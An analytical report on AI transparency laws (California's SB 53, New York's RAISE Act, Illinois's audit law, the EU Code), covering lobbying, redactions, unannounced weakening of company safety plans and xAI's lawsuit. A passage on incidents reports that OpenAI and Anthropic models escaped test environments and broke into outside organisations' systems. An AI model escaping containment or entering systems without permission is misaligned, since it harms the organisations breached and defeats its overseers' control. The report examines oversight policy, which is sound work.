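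On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A developer that had signed the EU Code would then have had to publish at most a summary of its safety plan. Lawmakers did not grant this. They let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

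The first round of cuts to SB 53 came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost the state. Cost might explain why the attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. It is a poor explanation for making the internal-use assessments confidential, because the state then had to set up a secure way to receive and store them. It is also a poor explanation for cutting the audits, because most of their cost would have fallen on the developers.

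Wiener's staff could have decided without any lobbying that, for security reasons, assessments of unreleased models should not go on the internet. This is a serious rival explanation for that change, since the working group had also advised care with specific vulnerabilities. But security concerns don't explain why a company may stay silent about a theft of model weights until somebody gets hurt, because a confidential report would have addressed those concerns.

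The sponsors preferred a weaker law to failing a second time, and Gounardes called his deal a pragmatic compromise. This explains why they were willing to make concessions in general, but someone else must have wanted each one.

### How the main edits score

The last column is a judgement based on the four signs. "Likely" means the edit would probably not have happened in that form without lobbying.

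| Edit | Earlier written request | Shared wording | Participant's account | Best rival explanation | Lobbying as a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047: publish redacted plans instead of filing full ones | Yes, from Anthropic | Some | Wiener, in general terms | A replacement was needed once the new agency was gone | Very likely |
| SB 53: less detail in published documents | Yes, from trade groups | Some | The committee | Fear of a veto | Very likely |
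| SB 53: internal-use assessments become confidential | Unclear; private complaints about trade secrets | Unclear | The committee | Security | Likely |
| SB 53: report stolen weights only after an injury | Unclear | Unclear | The committee | Avoiding false alarms | Likely |
| SB 53: contractors lose whistleblower protection | Yes, from Anthropic in 2024 | Little | The committee | Fear of a veto | Likely, but perhaps not by Anthropic |
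| RAISE Act: officials lose access to unredacted plans | Only for alignment with California | California's law | Gounardes, on pressure in general | Alignment | Possible |
| EU Code: summaries may omit sensitive commercial information | General warnings about trade secrets | Little | None | The AI Act's own protection of trade secrets | Possible |

Anthropic had also asked lawmakers to drop the new agency, which weakens the rival explanation for the SB 1047 edit. The trade groups' thanks to Wiener come close to an account from the lobbying side of why the detail in SB 53's published documents changed.

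The public evidence that Google and Microsoft influenced the EU Code's list of risks is stronger than that for industry influence on its confidentiality clauses.

Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the outcome also harms the public interest, so even a "very likely" in the table does not establish capture. For example, the SB 1047 edit has some of the best evidence of a company's influence, but it would have let the public read safety plans that the earlier draft sent only to the state.

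## What has been disclosed and withheld since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its redaction clause has so far mattered less than the dispute over it suggested. OpenAI's safety plan has no marked redactions, but it is written so generally that it contains little to redact. The best-documented loss of information since January came from ordinary redrafting rather than redaction.

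### The five developers' safety plans

The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies as covered by SB 53, and all five have published a safety plan of some kind. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates the public versions of such documents from twelve developers.

| Developer | Version in place on 1 January 2026 | Latest version | Developer's account of the latest changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
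| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | July 2026 | Changelog |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | None needed (new document) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | April 2026 | List of changes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Changelog |
| xAI | Frontier AI framework, December 2025 | June 2026 | None found |

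Anthropic was the first major developer to set out a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed 11 days later with a document that used the law's term, "frontier AI framework", instead of its earlier "Risk Management Framework". It is less clear whether Google and Meta wrote anything specifically for California. Both already had general safety frameworks that could serve as their plans, and both revised them in April.

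Zhu studied changes in wording and did not count redactions, so his data do not show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI have redacted anything or justified doing so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no marked redactions and therefore no justifications for them. It covers most of the expected topics, including risk tiers, security, incident response and who approves changes.

OpenAI discloses little that a reader could check. It says that it tests models against levels of performance "pre-determined to indicate that a deployment may have reached a capability threshold", but does not give the levels. Its tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons describe dangerous abilities in words, such as helping a novice to create a known biological threat. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory. On security, it lists encryption,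 logging and approval by several people for access to model weights, but does not say how many people or which systems. It says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

This is close to what the fictional developer could write to avoid publishing its threshold of 60 virology problems, with no visible gap and no stated reason. There are innocent explanations, since test scores go out of date quickly and OpenAI says it also relies on judgement about all the evidence. It publishes more detail about individual models in system cards. Still, anyone who measured openness by counting redactions would rate this plan as fully open.

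How much detail a plan must contain is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the choices California has yet to make in implementing the law. The report also describes SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. That description is generous, because officials have no express right to read redacted passages.

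### One document for California and the EU

OpenAI uses the same text as its safety plan in California and as the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety and Security Framework in the EU. The Code of Practice requires OpenAI to send that framework to the AI Office, so EU officials should have the longer document, while California receives what OpenAI itself describes as a summary.

That may be lawful, because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it shows what the looser wording of September 2025 allows. The Californian plan was supposed to be more informative than the EU summary, but OpenAI's plan and summary are identical. EU readers probably still got a fuller summary than they would have under the Code alone, because the Code requires publication only where it is necessary to reduce risk, and SB 53 has no such condition. Anthropic's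 and xAI's plans also use the EU's term "systemic risk", which suggests that they too were written for both places.

OpenAI's treatment of model reports is more confusing. It says it documents its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", and that California calls these transparency reports. But under the Code, the model report is a confidential document for the AI Office, while California requires transparency reports to be public. OpenAI also says it publishes details in system cards, presumably to satisfy California's requirement.

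The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### Separate plans for the law and for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two safety documents. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

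SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes under the law. A company that puts its firmest promises in a separate document can change or break them with less legal risk, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply. OpenAI draws this distinction, writing that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

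The separation can be defended because companies would make fewer voluntary promises if each one could lead to a $1 million penalty. A second document lets them say more than they are prepared to be sued over, but readers then have to work out which promises are legally enforceable. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved commitments on security audits into a compliance document without mentioning the move in its account of the changes.

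### Changes that readers are not told about

Zhu's study comes closest so far to measuring how these plans have changed under the law. He traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies and classed a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a promise or what the company would disclose. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

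The eight revisions for which the company had published an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent on a strict reading, under which the account must identify both the change and its direction. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the general class of commitment. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weakened commitments were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

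The strict rate did not improve after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after. Two of the later five were by Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, which are not on the Public Press's list. Without them the later rate is 64%, hardly different from the earlier one. The largest of the remaining three was Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy, but SB 53's duty to justify changes probably applies to Anthropic's compliance plan instead. Zhu says there are too few revisions to support a causal claim.

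A more basic problem is that language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, helped with the first round of coding and performed all the reliability checks. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two further models agreed well with him on which changes were material, but much less on which ones a company had announced. Their scores on the latter, 0.59 and 0.60, were below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about partly announced changes, so the direction of the results seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

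A few of the individual changes are more telling than the averages:

- xAI's December 2025 plan accepted a model for release if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on a test called MASK. This was a remarkably low bar, but anyone could have checked it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk.
- In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. It told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
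- In February 2026 Microsoft began reviewing its framework every 12 months instead of every six. Its changelog said this was "to align with regulatory obligations", so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter habit.
- Meta's April revision added 57 commitments. It also changed the response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", and the changelog said so.

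xAI's June revision looks like the most serious case. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened the plan, and found no account of any of them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and his definition of "material" is for single commitments, while the statute leaves the term undefined for the plan as a whole. But with that many changes, xAI would have difficulty arguing that nothing material had happened.

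Anthropic publishes a changelog for its compliance plan, which had reached its fourth version by July, but the first three versions were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked for them. In the March entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier versions, a new reader cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

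Older measures offer only a rough baseline. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose various categories of information. According to Zhu's summary, the index showed that transparency had declined after an initial improvement. The 2025 edition came too early to show SB 53's effects, and the index addresses a different question from Zhu's.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

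In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a non-profit watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. Its complaint concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had treated the new model as high-risk, but the watchdog said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

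OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That criticism is fair, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means when it might be about to break it. OpenAI's reading has some basis, though, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

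Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but it does not appear to have announced any action since. The group cannot sue, because only the attorney general can take a breach of the disclosure rules to court, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

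The watchdog could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a specific sentence about safeguards and a risk rating for the model. If OpenAI had redacted the sentence, the watchdog would have had nothing to compare with the release. The same complaint would be harder to make today. The relevant promise was in the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its plan under SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate", a commitment that an outsider would struggle to show the company had broken.

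### Incidents and the confidential reports

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped from their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Most people would expect a law on AI incidents to cover events like these.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in and that Senator Wiener has called that a mistake. The law counts loss of control only after a death or injury. The bill's July 2025 text included property damage and might have covered the break-in, depending on how much it cost Hugging Face.

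Officials elsewhere had to ask for information without a reporting law. On 4 August, in a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, so the attorneys general apparently relied on journalists for at least part of what they knew.

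OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring would cover the type of incident that the law missed. However, the quoted passage is about monitoring, and the state would learn nothing from monitoring unless developers also had to report what they find.

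The reports that companies must file are still not public. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received, if any. The summary will not have to cover the assessments of models in internal use. On the default schedule, each large developer should have sent three of these assessments by the end of September.

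It is also uncertain what those assessments contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on the specific information that developers should provide. They propose four headings: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of it. Their proposal covers both public documents and private filings, and considers the risks of disclosing each item. California could adopt something similar without changing who may read the results. The Carnegie report says the state still needs to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents, and one of the report's authors, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. (Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic.)

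### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The most direct attack on compulsory disclosure has been a court challenge to another Californian law. AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used for training. Like SB 53, it took effect on 1 January 2026, but it has no clause that lets a company redact trade secrets.

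xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law came into force. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and said that information about its datasets was valuable because it was not public.

xAI relies mainly on the Fifth Amendment rule that Hattingh discussed. It says that its choice and use of training data are trade secrets, that publication would permanently destroy them, and that the state would therefore be taking its property. IAPP reports that xAI also brought claims under the First and Fourteenth Amendments, including that the law violates its freedom of speech.

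In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He allowed the case to proceed, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. According to PPC Land, he found xAI's property claim too abstract. The company needed to show that the particular information it would have to publish met the legal definition of a trade secret.

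The more precisely xAI describes its secrets, the more it risks revealing them, but courts can read evidence in private. The harder question is whether a "high-level summary" would reveal any secret at all. Saying that a model was trained on public web pages and licensed news articles would help a rival very little.

xAI's boldest version of the claim is that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, like the seizure of someone's land, so that the court need not weigh the company's interests against the public's. A commentary by LawAI says its author knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument over trade secrets. The more usual approach would look at what xAI could reasonably have expected, which was the main issue in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so the March ruling is far from final.

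SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably survive even if xAI won its property claim, because both let developers redact trade secrets. A win would affect future laws, since any that adopted Hattingh's limit on trade-secret redactions might require the government to compensate companies. Giving regulators access would be legally safer, because information remains a trade secret if officials keep it confidential.

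A victory on free-speech grounds could damage disclosure laws more, because allowing companies to redact information would not resolve a free-speech objection, just as it would not resolve NetChoice's objection to the RAISE Act.

AB 2013 may be cheap to ignore. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which suggests that a developer might rationally accept them if an honest summary would expose it to larger claims under copyright or privacy law. So a company could have a strong reason, unrelated to competition, to withhold details of its training data.

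### Illinois brings back the auditor

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had dropped a similar requirement the year before. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

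The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. Such rules are sensible when the documents describe how to access model weights, but a developer could also make them burdensome enough to hinder the audit.

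The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer may redact on the same grounds as in SB 53 and must again describe and justify what it removes.

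DLA Piper (2026) points out that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An independent party will see the redacted passages, but the state will see only what the developer leaves in. California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the full audit report on request.

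This would still be an improvement, because an auditor could catch the fictional developer breaking its redacted rule about copying model weights. The developer could then try to redact the details on cybersecurity grounds, but it would have more trouble hiding that the auditor had found a material deviation, because it must also publish a summary of the findings. It is less certain that auditors will check the redactions themselves. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as covering the law's requirements for safety plans, and an auditor might or might not read that to include whether each redaction was necessary.

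Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. As in California, the state will publish only aggregated information about these incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that compliance with federal rules may eventually satisfy the state's requirements, including the audits, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. If audits under the federal rules were confidential, the public might lose access to the redacted audit reports before many had been published.

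The audit requirement survived what *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a "fierce tech lobby", which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. It is unclear what companies asked for on confidentiality. A cautious developer would want both the auditor's confidentiality rules and the state's lack of access to the full report, but that alone is poor evidence that anyone lobbied for them. New York's lawmakers removed a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025, although the Center says the requirement was passed and later removed.

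Wiener said in February that audits could return to California too, under its next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By then, developers that operate in both states will have to prepare for auditors anyway, so it will be harder to oppose a Californian requirement because of its cost.
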